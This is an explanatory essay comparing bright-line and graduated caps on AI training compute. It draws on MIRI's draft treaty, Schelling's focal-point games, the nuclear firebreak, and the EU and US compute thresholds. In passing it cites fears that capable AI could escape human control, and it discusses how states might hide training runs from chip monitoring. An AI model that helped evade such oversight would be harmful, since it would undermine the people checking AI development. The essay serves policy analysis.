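# Sharp or graduated limits on AI training compute: which coordinates rivals, and which provokes crises

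## What is a compute cap, and what would it mean to cross one?

A compute cap is a rule that forbids anyone to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a stated amount of computation. Several proposals for international agreements on AI contain one. Supporters of these proposals generally fear that a sufficiently capable system could escape human control, and they want governments to step in before anyone builds it. The limit can be a bright line, which allows all training below a single number and forbids all training above it. It can also be graduated, with several tiers that place more duties on a project as it moves from one to the next.

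The choice between sharp and graduated limits matters because the parties to an agreement would be rivals, above all the United States and China. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that rivals can converge on a clear line because each expects the other to expect it. He called such a point of convergence a focal point. But having only one line may turn any crossing, even a suspected one, into a confrontation. The strength of each argument depends partly on practical matters, starting with what a compute cap counts and who could check the count.

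### Training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. In a training run, computers feed the model text or other data, compare its predictions with what the data contain, and adjust the numbers so that its predictions improve slightly. Developers begin with pretraining on a broad body of data, then use post-training to shape the model for particular uses. Running the finished model to answer questions, known as inference, also takes computation but doesn't change the numbers.

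Training compute is the total number of simple arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train a model. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which sets out a "Compute Pause Button" of hardware and legal controls for halting large training runs, notes that regulatory proposals cite both kinds of figure, such as 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a run. A cluster that sustained 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^25 FLOP in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

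The general formula is short:

training compute = number of chips × useful operations per second per chip × seconds of training

The word "useful" is there because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. One proposed cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every cognitive task. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, 16 H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, would need 730 days to perform that many operations. Sixteen chips running for 730 days, or about 63 million seconds, give about 1.01 billion chip-seconds. Dividing 10^24 by that figure gives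 about 9.9 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip.

That rate is fairly high. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and about half that with more precise 16-bit numbers. MIRI's example therefore implies half the 8-bit maximum, or nearly all of the 16-bit maximum. The first is more likely, because *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which is the text of the draft itself, bases its cost estimates on 50% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic. A developer who trained in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of the maximum would need about five years for the same run. An outside observer who knew only the number of chips and the dates could therefore misjudge the total compute by a factor of two or three.

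A low cap is harder to police than a high one because smaller runs need fewer chips. At MIRI's rate, 1,000 chips reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days, and 100,000 chips reach 10^26 FLOP in the same time. MIRI concedes that the larger installation is far easier to notice. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is low. MIRI estimates that such a run costs around a million dollars, and two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, used roughly four and five times as much compute, respectively.

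### Why limit compute and not capabilities?

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, which may be too late if the model is dangerous. The developer can, however, calculate training compute in advance using the formula above. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the dangers nobody has thought to test for. They would still use broad capability tests to decide when the compute limit needs revising.

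The other main argument is that states could verify a cap, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips and a handful of firms dominate the supply chain. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how their owners use them. A state could then at least count its rival's chips without having to trust what the rival reports.

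In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for a series of capability thresholds, with developers proving that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. They prefer to measure capability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next word of a text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is closer than compute to what people worry about. But outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. The same article reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

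Compute has its own weaknesses as a proxy for danger, which MIRI acknowledges. A model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more if it has better data or algorithms. Researchers understand fairly well how pretraining compute affects performance, but they know much less about the effect of extra compute in post-training or during use. The compute needed for a given level of capability also falls over time. MIRI cites a 2024 estimate that it falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. Even at threefold, a developer could in two years do with 10^24 FLOP what takes 9 × 10^24 today, which is more than either of the 2025 models mentioned above used. MIRI proposes restricting research on algorithms as well as compute. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose having an expert panel regularly revise the threshold.

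No one knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. MIRI calls its own figure of 10^24 a gamble and sets it well below the frontier for that reason. Parties to an agreement would therefore be upholding a limit that none of them could show to be right.

### The limit and the response

How sharp a limit is and how automatic the response to a crossing is are separate design choices, though they are easy to confuse. A speed limit is sharp, for example, but a police officer can still let a speeding driver off with a warning. The phrase "red line" tends to merge the two choices, because it means a limit whose crossing another state has threatened to punish, and people readily picture an exact boundary with instant punishment for crossing it.

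With compute, the two choices give four combinations:

| | Automatic response | Stepped response |
|---|---|---|
| **Bright line** | Chips shut a cluster down as soon as its training run passes 10^24 FLOP. | Every run above 10^24 FLOP counts as a breach. Other states first ask for an explanation, then demand an inspection, then impose sanctions. |
| **Graduated limit** | Chips need a new licence at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and stop at any mark for which the owner has none. | Developers must declare runs above 10^22 FLOP and may not exceed 10^24. A missing declaration brings a query; a forbidden run brings sanctions, and sabotage if it continues. |

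Al Ramiah and colleagues come close to the first of these when they suggest hardware that automatically shuts down large clusters above a set threshold. An October 2026 working paper goes further and removes the need for a response. The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote it with others, explain the idea in Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would make only chips that run existing models and are of no practical use for training new ones.

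MIRI's draft belongs in the bottom right-hand corner. It has two thresholds, and its penalties range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting a project "if needed". An ordered series of responses like this, from mild to severe, is called an escalation ladder. OpenAI's plan is also a graduated limit, but it does not specify the response. Altman and Brockman accept that applying their standards will take "some degree of judgment", and Diario TI points out that they name neither a verifier nor a consequence for a laboratory that ignores the limits.

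The two choices are separate, so showing that automatic retaliation is reckless does not show that the line should be blurred. Automatic responses also differ in how much harm a mistake does. If a chip stops a run by mistake, the developer loses some days of work and can appeal. A state might instead set up a tripwire, a visible commitment that makes its response close to automatic. If that response is an attack on a data centre, the state cannot undo it after a mistake.

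### Four kinds of breach

Suppose two states have agreed on a sharp limit of 10^24 FLOP, and one accuses the other of crossing it. At least four different things may have happened.

A government or company may exceed the limit deliberately, and would most likely try to hide the run. MIRI regards large covert clusters as an ongoing problem for its scheme, and it doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, the size at which monitoring would begin under its draft. Scher and colleagues would combine many sources to find hidden chips, including power consumption records, whistleblowers, and inspections of sites that another party has challenged.

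A developer can also breach a cap by accident. For example, it might plan a run of 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP, lose some of the work to a hardware fault and repeat a tenth of the run, bringing the total to 1.045 × 10^24, just over the limit. MIRI expects accidents to be rarer under a compute cap than under a capability limit, because developers can calculate their compute use beforehand. It also sets its lower threshold, 10^22 FLOP, high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident. The risk is greatest for serious developers who work right up to the limit, which a bright line encourages.

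In a disputed breach, the two sides agree on what happened but disagree on how to count it, so even an exact cap is ambiguous until they agree on the counting rules. The developer with the hardware fault might say that the lost work added nothing to the model and should not count. Post-training raises the same problem. A model with 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining and 8 × 10^22 of post-training exceeds the cap only if the two are counted together. MIRI's draft addresses this case with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, but MIRI accepts that the rules for counting FLOP still need to be defined more precisely.

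Finally, the accusation may be false, either because the accuser misread its own data (a false alarm) or because it is lying. False alarms are easy to make about compute because capacity is much easier to see than use. At MIRI's rate, a hall of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about 28 hours. It could also spend years answering customers' questions with an old model and never train anything. Scher and colleagues therefore make telling inference from training the first task of chip monitoring, but a rival with only satellite pictures and an estimate of the electricity supply cannot do that.

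On the first day, these four cases may look much alike to the rival government, which sees an estimate above the line and a denial. Diplomats already face a small version of this problem. The United States and China are setting up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in the same article that the two governments would still have to agree on the threshold at which one must notify the other.

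### The position in December 2026

As far as public reporting shows, no governments had agreed on a compute cap by the beginning of December 2026. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and the two presidents agreed on the incident channel at their summit later that month. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Donald Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no detail of their content, timing or application. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that involve AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control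 of military SI*. The same article quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The pressure for limits comes more from the laboratories and some legislators. On 30 November Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, asked Congress to give the government power to halt the development of models too powerful to contain easily, and to bar developers from using their latest models to train successors for 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wants an outright pause and a ban on superintelligence. Amodei's waiting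 periods are a kind of bright line, but they are measured in days, and OpenAI's thresholds would rest mainly on perplexity. A cap in FLOP remains a proposal from researchers and campaigners, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not yet exist.

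## Why did Schelling expect clear lines to hold?

Suppose two governments were negotiating a compute cap that both wanted. Each would probably accept a somewhat worse limit than the one it was asking for, because it would prefer a poor agreement to none, and each would suspect the same of the other. Neither would then have a reason to stop at any particular figure, because it could always hold out for a little more and reasonably hope to get it. Schelling (1980) took up this general problem in the third chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, and his answer is the main theoretical argument for bright lines.

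Schelling reasoned that an agreement has to be a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. But what one side expects depends on what it thinks the other expects of it, and so on without end. He proposed that these expectations settle on an outcome that stands out from the ones around it, such as an equal split, a round number, an old border or the terms of an earlier deal. A negotiator who has stopped there can answer a demand for more concessions by asking "If not here, where?" That reply doesn't work at an unremarkable point, because the next point along is just as good.

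A party that has been demanding 60 per cent of something can dig in at 50, but if it falls back to 49, the other side will assume that it is still sliding and will keep pushing. The last percentage point is worth very little in itself, but by giving it up the party loses its stopping place. Schelling made the same point about troops who retreat to a river. Both armies can expect the troops to make a stand there, and if the troops give up the river, neither army would expect them to hold anywhere else. The river also helps the advancing side, which can push its enemy back that far without seeming to demand unlimited retreat.

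Schelling thought that real negotiations often ended this way. When governments discussed how to fund UNRRA, the United Nations relief agency of the 1940s, they considered many formulas and settled on a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. He admitted that the United States had wanted that formula all along. Cases like this are weak evidence, since a prominent outcome may also be fair or suit the strongest party. He therefore looked for situations in which only prominence could explain an agreement.

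### Schelling's coordination games

Schelling's evidence came from games whose players could not communicate. Each player tried to match the answer of a partner or of everyone else, and any answer was correct if enough people chose it. Most of the questions had about 40 respondents, whom Schelling called an unscientific sample.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | 36 chose heads, 6 tails |
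| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the top left |
| Divide $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 made the piles equal |
| Name a sum of money | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000 |
| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Meet someone in New York, with no place or time arranged | A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon |
| Meet another parachutist, using a map with one bridge | 7 of 8 went to the bridge |

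Most of these results are far better than chance. Two people who ticked squares at random would match one time in 16, but two people drawn from Schelling's 41 respondents would match about a third of the time on the top-left square alone.

Uniqueness mattered as much as prominence. On a map with one house and many crossroads, eleven people chose the house and met there, while four others each chose a different crossroads. Prominent features do little to help people coordinate if there are several of them, which is a reason to worry about any agreement with several equally conspicuous thresholds.

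The players in these games all wanted the same outcome, but rivals do not, so Schelling also ran versions in which the players' preferences differed. In one, players A and B again chose heads or tails. If both chose heads, A received $3 and B received $2, and if both chose tails, the amounts were reversed. If their choices differed, neither received anything. Sixteen of the 22 As and 15 of the 22 Bs chose heads, even though heads was worse for the Bs. If every A were paired with every B, 58% of the pairs would match.

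Schelling emphasised that the players together did substantially better than they would have by choosing at random, but all of the gain went to the As. On his figures, an A would average $1.66 and a B $1.25, the same amount each would average if both tossed a coin. Heads was still the right choice for a B who knew what the As were doing, because it was worth $1.45 on average and tails only 82 cents. The players on the worse side of a focal point may go along with it because they can't do better alone.

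Another game comes closer to an arms agreement. Two commanders each had to draw a line on a map for their troops to occupy. Both wanted as much land as possible, but they would have to fight if their lines overlapped or left an appreciable gap. Twenty-eight players drew the line exactly along a river on the map. The other 15 drew 14 different lines, and of the 56 possible pairings of opposing commanders within that group, only one would have avoided a clash.

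Two further results bear on the choice between simple and complicated limits. Schelling asked players with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without communicating, and most divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most players on both sides split the tax evenly. The extra facts were arguably relevant to a fair division, but they made it harder to guess which principle the other player would use. In another game, one player had lost $16 and the other had found it, and they had to write down compatible claims or get nothing. A mediator suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 players took the suggestion, so an outsider can apparently create a focal point by proposing one, if nobody proposes another.

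Schelling accepted that focal points would have less force between parties who can communicate, as governments can. But he thought they would keep some force, because talking doesn't change what makes an even split or a river stand out.

### Gas, Korea and differences in kind

Enemies in a war can hardly negotiate, so limits on how they fight mostly have to be tacit. Schelling concluded that such limits must differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. He added that both sides must be ready to accept an unfair or inconvenient limit, because it may be the only one they can both find.

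His first example was poison gas in the Second World War. Two enemies can separately arrive at the rule "no gas", but a rule of "some gas" has to specify how much, where and in what circumstances. The belligerents might have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in defence, or only after a warning, and some of these rules might have treated the two sides more evenly than a total ban. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other had in mind, and one wrong guess could have ended the chance of any limit.

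The gas case is more complicated than this suggests. Schelling noted that the rule had antecedents, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of gas in war. Japan used gas in China, against forces that could not reply in kind. Fear of retaliation therefore probably accounts for much of the restraint. The focal-point argument explains why the restraint, where it existed, took the form of a complete ban.

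The Korean War had several limits at once. The Yalu River marked the border with China, and American aircraft did not bomb air bases on the Chinese side. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that Chinese aircraft from Manchuria would touch their wheels down at North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets, so that the raids counted as coming from North Korea. This made no military difference and served only to keep the raids within an unwritten rule. He also thought the 38th parallel, the old boundary between North and South, had been a powerful focus for the eventual stalemate. Yet North Korean forces had crossed it in June 1950, and United Nations forces crossed it the other way that autumn. A focal point can show two armies where to stop once both want to stop, but it does not protect against a side that expects to win outright.

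Schelling's example of military aid shows the difference between kind and degree. The United States sent equipment to the French forces in Indochina, but no troops. Schelling thought that it could have added air support and others would have recognised that as limited to the air, but that if it had sent a few ground troops, no one would have believed in a ceiling on the number. In his Nobel lecture, he said people would see a single company of American infantry as a greater act of participation in a war than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. The supplies would have far more military effect, but only sending soldiers changes whether the United States has troops in the war.

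These limits get their authority partly from what may follow if they fail. If one side breaks a rule, neither can be sure that they will find another in time to stop the war from widening. A government that would gain from a small violation therefore has to weigh that gain against losing the whole rule, and perhaps other rules too, since each violation is evidence that such rules don't bind. This risk is supposed to make a sharp line sturdier than a graduated limit, where each further step brings only a slightly larger loss than the one before.

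### The nuclear firebreak

By the late 1950s the line between nuclear and conventional weapons had lost much of its physical basis. Engineers could make nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs, and some American planners saw the small ones as ordinary artillery. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling accepted the technical point but wrote that nuclear weapons are different because of "a powerful tradition that they are different". He thought a limit needs something distinctive for expectations to form around, but gets its authority from those expectations.

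Schelling proposed asking a group of people to write down, separately, a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They could specify sizes, targets, users, frequency or anything else, but would win a prize only if all their answers matched. He predicted that people who wrote something simple and absolute would find partners, and that people who wrote anything more refined would find few or none. He gave no results, so this remains a thought experiment. It also raises a problem for supporters of bright lines, because a ban on all use and no limit at all are both simple answers. If a ban broke down, the next most obvious limit might allow much heavier use.

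Some in the American government opposed the firebreak, strategists' term for the gap between nuclear and conventional war. In 1953 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that it should break down what he called a false distinction. Two years later President Dwight Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets just as one would use a bullet. Schelling contrasts these statements with President Lyndon Johnson's 1964 statement that there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon and that no nation had used a nuclear weapon in war for "19 peril-filled years". Johnson was treating the years of non-use as something valuable that any new use would destroy.

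A sharp line can erode without anyone crossing it, through exceptions that look harmless, so people who wanted to keep the firebreak defended it even where a particular nuclear explosion might have done little harm. The neutron bomb was a small weapon that would kill with radiation and do comparatively little damage to buildings. Its critics feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and under President Jimmy Carter the opposition kept it out of production. Critics also opposed using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours, because the world would get used to them. Schelling had seen this possibility in 1960, and he argued that a government that wanted the freedom to use nuclear weapons ought to weaken the distinction in advance, for instance with a large programme of "nuclear dynamite" for moving earth.

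By 2005 the tradition of not using nuclear weapons had lasted 60 years. The United States had fought in Korea and Vietnam without using them, and the Soviet Union had accepted defeat in Afghanistan without, as far as Schelling knew, any public discussion of using them. These wars test the taboo better than the Cold War standoff does, because the enemies could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Schelling said the prospect of retaliation had kept the two superpowers from using them on each other. Still, this is only one history, and the wars differed in many ways besides the strength of the taboo.

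Schelling grew less certain about what would follow a breach. In 1960 he wrote that the first use would discredit this limit "for all time". In his Nobel lecture he said we do not know whether the tradition could have recovered if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea or Nixon in Vietnam. The horror might have strengthened the inhibition, or the weapons might have proved effective and become normal. On this later view, there is only a risk that a broken rule will have no successor, but that risk can still deter a government that takes it seriously.

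### What later experiments found

Schelling's games with conflicting interests were small and informal, and economists have since run more careful ones. In the best-known challenge, *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that players often coordinate on a prominent label when both receive the same reward, but that even a tiny difference in rewards makes the label much less effective.

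Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's main game was very close to Schelling's heads and tails. Anonymous pairs of students chose X or Y, and could win real money if they matched. The instructions are in the *Web Appendix to “The Power of Focal Points is Limited”*. In the equal version, each player received $5 for matching on either letter. In the unequal version, player 1 received $5 and player 2 received $6 if both chose X, and the amounts were reversed if both chose Y. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), who later ran a similar experiment, report the original results in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*. With equal rewards, 76% of players chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time. With unequal rewards, only 33% of the player 1s chose X, against 61% of the player 2s, and the expected rate of matching fell to 46%.

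Most players on each side chose the letter that paid them an extra dollar. They did slightly worse than if they had tossed coins, and on these figures each would average a little over $2.50. If everyone had chosen X, player 1 would have received $5 and player 2 $6.

Ordinary game theory, which ignores labels, predicts something close to this. Suppose player 2 chooses X with probability 6/11 and Y with probability 5/11. Player 1 then expects $5 × 6/11 from choosing X and $6 × 5/11 from choosing Y. Both come to about $2.73, so player 1 has no reason to prefer either. The same holds with the roles exchanged, which makes this an equilibrium: neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player picks the letter they like better 6 times in 11, and the chance that they match is

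2 × (6/11) × (5/11) = 60/121, or about 49.6%.

A focal point is useful to the extent that it lifts players above that figure. With unequal rewards, X did not.

Parravano and Poulsen tested whether people take more care when more money is at stake. Each of 288 students at the University of East Anglia made a single choice between the letters A and B. The experiment used three levels of reward, and in the unequal games the better outcome always paid a fifth more than the worse one.

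| Reward for matching | Expected matching, equal rewards | Expected matching, unequal rewards |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 (or £0.50 and £0.60) | 74.6% | 49.7% |
| £5 (or £5 and £6) | 71.6% | 50.0% |
| £15 (or £15 and £18) | 95.8% | 49.7% |

The highest stakes led players with identical interests to coordinate on the focal point almost perfectly, but tripling the stakes made no difference when their interests differed slightly. Parravano and Poulsen suggest, as one interpretation, that unequal rewards lead people to think about what each of them will get, while equal rewards lead them to ask what the pair should do.

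Schelling's own players did better than this with a larger difference in rewards. They matched 58% of the time, while the calculation above would give 48% for prizes of $3 and $2. This may be because heads is a stronger convention than X or A. But his informal sample of 44 people can't outweigh the later experiments, and his claim that the disadvantaged party will usually give way now looks too strong.

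### Rivals who prefer different lines

Rival states will usually care which of two limits is chosen. A country with more chips than its competitor might want a higher compute cap, and one with better algorithms might accept a lower one. If those governments had to choose the same cap without communicating, the experiments suggest that they would succeed about as often as if each had picked one of the two at random.

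Governments choosing a limit can talk to each other, which is the main reason for caution about applying the laboratory results to them. The review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* notes that experimenters, for the sake of control, have often used games with one simultaneous round and limited communication. States can talk for years and watch how each other's conduct changes. They can also even out the rewards, for instance by giving the side that dislikes the chosen limit something it wants elsewhere in the agreement. But talking can also make agreement harder. Schelling observed that a lone proposal can attract agreement even from a party that rejects it, so long as nobody makes a rival proposal. Once each government has announced its own line, neither line has that advantage.

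The experiments also provide little evidence about cases in which failure is catastrophic. In both sets of unequal games, a mismatch cost a player five or six times as much as the difference between the two prizes. That ratio may be much higher for states that fear a war or the loss of control over a dangerous technology. Parravano and Poulsen raised the prizes and the difference between them together, so they did not test what happens when the prizes grow and the difference stays the same.

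Schelling's argument is also more convincing about keeping a line than about choosing one. The students had to choose without any history to draw on. Two governments that have signed a treaty already know which line they are using, and each can see that a small violation would reopen the whole question. The argument gives negotiators good reason to prefer a line that stands out, but much less reason to think that the line's prominence will bring them to an agreement.

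### Brodie's objection

Bernard Brodie, one of the first strategists to write about nuclear weapons, never much liked this approach. According to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, Schelling sent him an early copy of the essay that became the chapter on limited war, and Brodie replied that he had dealt with many of the same issues years before. They still kept up what Brodie called a "rugged friendship" and went on criticising each other's drafts.

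In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option*, written in the mid-1960s, Brodie attacked the firebreak theory. Its supporters held that the only practical way to prevent escalation was to strictly observe the line between nuclear and other weapons, and they wanted a large build-up of conventional forces, especially in Europe, to make that possible. Brodie thought that using tactical nuclear weapons, or threatening to, was at least as likely to check a war as to widen it. In his view, everything depended on what the enemy appeared to intend, and on its hopes and fears. He rejected as "mechanistic" the idea that crossing some barrier should automatically lead to a decision to use the weapons. An enemy that has blundered into a fight and wants a way out should be treated differently from one that set out to conquer Europe, even if both have crossed the same line.

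Part of this argument is against tripwires and other automatic responses, but a bright line does not require them. Schelling pointed out that no law obliged the United States to take notice of Russian pilots who joined a limited war.

The rest of the objection is harder to answer, and the best reply is in the appendix on nuclear weapons, which Schelling had written some years earlier. Governments can't observe intentions, so they infer them from actions, some of which are much easier to interpret than others. An army that stops at a border has shown something about its aims that an army stopping 40 miles beyond it has not. If an army crosses the border, the other side can reasonably conclude that it has rejected the limit, and has to consider what it would concede by doing nothing. On this view, a clear line is one of the few ways enemies can show each other their intentions.

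Some evidence suggests that the nuclear line worked like this even for a government that denied its existence. Through the 1960s the Soviet Union officially held that a war in Europe could not stay non-nuclear. Yet it spent heavily on conventional forces there, including aircraft to carry conventional bombs, which Schelling argued would have been useless in a war that was bound to become nuclear. He inferred that Soviet leaders recognised the line and thought being able to stay behind it was worth a great deal of money. The spending shows at least that they thought a conventional war was possible, but not that they would have kept to the line in a war they were losing, which was the situation in which Brodie wanted commanders to think about the enemy's fears.

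Schelling's reply also depends on both sides being able to see the crossing and agree that it was deliberate. A nuclear explosion or an army crossing the Yalu leaves little doubt about what has happened. If a government has only an estimate that its rival has exceeded a limit, it may mistake its own measurement error for a deliberate violation. Brodie's advice to look at the enemy's hopes and fears is much more useful in that case.

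## Can a number of FLOP work as a focal point?

Schelling thought that an unspoken limit had to differ from its alternatives in kind, but a compute cap differs from other possible caps only in degree. A training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP can use the same chips, data and software as a run of 10^24 and last twice as long. A government that wanted its rival to stop at 10^24 FLOP could not point to a natural boundary, such as a river or border, and the rival could fairly ask why it shouldn't stop a little later.

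Numbers can still be focal points, as 1 and $1,000,000 were in Schelling's games, where they stood out only because of how people count. A compute cap would also be written into a negotiated agreement, so rivals wouldn't have to guess the number without communicating. The number would only need to be prominent enough to survive later pressure to change it.

### What could make one number stand out?

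Researchers write training compute in powers of ten, and regulators have copied them. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on how much compute should make a model legally "general-purpose". Its working paper proposed about 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick. The final guidelines used 10^23, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. The Commission raised its figure to the next power of ten rather than to 3 × 10^22 or 5 × 10^22.

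A power of ten also gives a negotiator some answer to "If not here, where?", because the next equally round figure above 10^24 is ten times higher. A state that asks for 2 × 10^24 has no good reason to stop there rather than at 3 × 10^24, so its rival can refuse the small concession on the grounds that it would lead to larger ones.

But somebody already uses every power of ten from 10^22 to 10^26 as a threshold. MIRI's draft uses 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24, European law uses 10^23 and 10^25, and American laws use 10^26. A negotiator could cite a precedent for whichever number suited their country. This resembles Schelling's map with many crossroads, where no single crossroads stands out. Whether a limit is a round number also depends on the unit. At MIRI's assumed chip speed, one H100 would take 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, and nobody would pick 32 years as a natural limit.

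The largest model anyone has already trained is another possible stopping place. "No bigger than what exists" is easy to explain, and it makes the present position a boundary, as armies do with an old border. But outsiders rarely know how much compute that model used. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, developers seldom report their training compute. A limit at the current maximum would also favour the country that held the record and give both countries a reason to train something larger before they signed.

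A ban on all new frontier training sounds most like Schelling's "no gas", but "frontier" probably needs a number to define it. A ban on all training would avoid that problem, but it would forbid training spam filters and software that reads medical scans. Even MIRI, which wants a halt, invites exceptions to its limits for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A power of ten with some legal history therefore looks like the most practical candidate, although several numbers qualify.

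### The thresholds already in law

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known compute threshold. As of 27 July 2026, according to *Article 51* from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model then counts as posing a systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

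The presumption is not absolute in either direction. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which predates the Joint Research Centre study with the same main title, explains that a provider above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent, and it can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

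Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes how the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The amendments did not change the figure of 10^25 FLOP.

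In the United States, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers above it had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. The Secretary of Commerce could revise the numbers. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 figure remains in state law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use it to define a frontier model. Large developers of such models must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Because the number is part of the definition in both states, a developer has no presumption to rebut. California's legislature would have to change its figure, although a state department must review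 the definitions every year.

The continued use of 10^26 FLOP is modest evidence that a compute number can become a convention. Legislators in two states could have chosen another figure after the federal order lapsed, but kept the one people in the field already knew.

However, none of these laws forbids anyone to train a model of any size, which limits their value as precedents for a cap. A threshold that triggers duties can misclassify a particular model without doing much harm. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), lawmakers use compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to pick out potentially dangerous systems early and give them more attention. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that the cruder a proxy for risk is, the less burdensome and more provisional the requirements that depend on it should be. They would use compute as a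 first filter and then decide on safety measures by testing what the model can do.

A cap does the reverse, because it attaches the most definitive requirement to a crude proxy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns against feeding compute thresholds directly into high-stakes decisions. Heim and Koessler are more willing to rely on compute alone where a threshold is so high that it affects only a handful of rich companies, but that exception would hardly cover MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a run costing about a million dollars would reach. MIRI replies that tests come too late if the model is dangerous. Supporters of a cap can accept all that Heim and Koessler say about the proxy's weakness and still think a crude limit is better than none.

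### How well does FLOP measure what matters?

Much of the criticism of compute thresholds dates from 2024. MIRI cites a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker for each of the main weaknesses it concedes in its own thresholds. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects that such one-dimensional thresholds depart from the AI Act's original principle of technological neutrality. Newer technical work has mostly shown where the link between compute and capability is weakest.

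Better training data can improve a particular skill with little extra compute. Erben and colleagues describe research on a set of school mathematics problems where 80% accuracy had once seemed to require a model with about 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Fine-tuning on carefully made artificial data raised the accuracy of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%, using only about 2% more compute than its original training. The smaller models still seemed less flexible than large ones across different subjects, so compute still seems to matter for broader ability.

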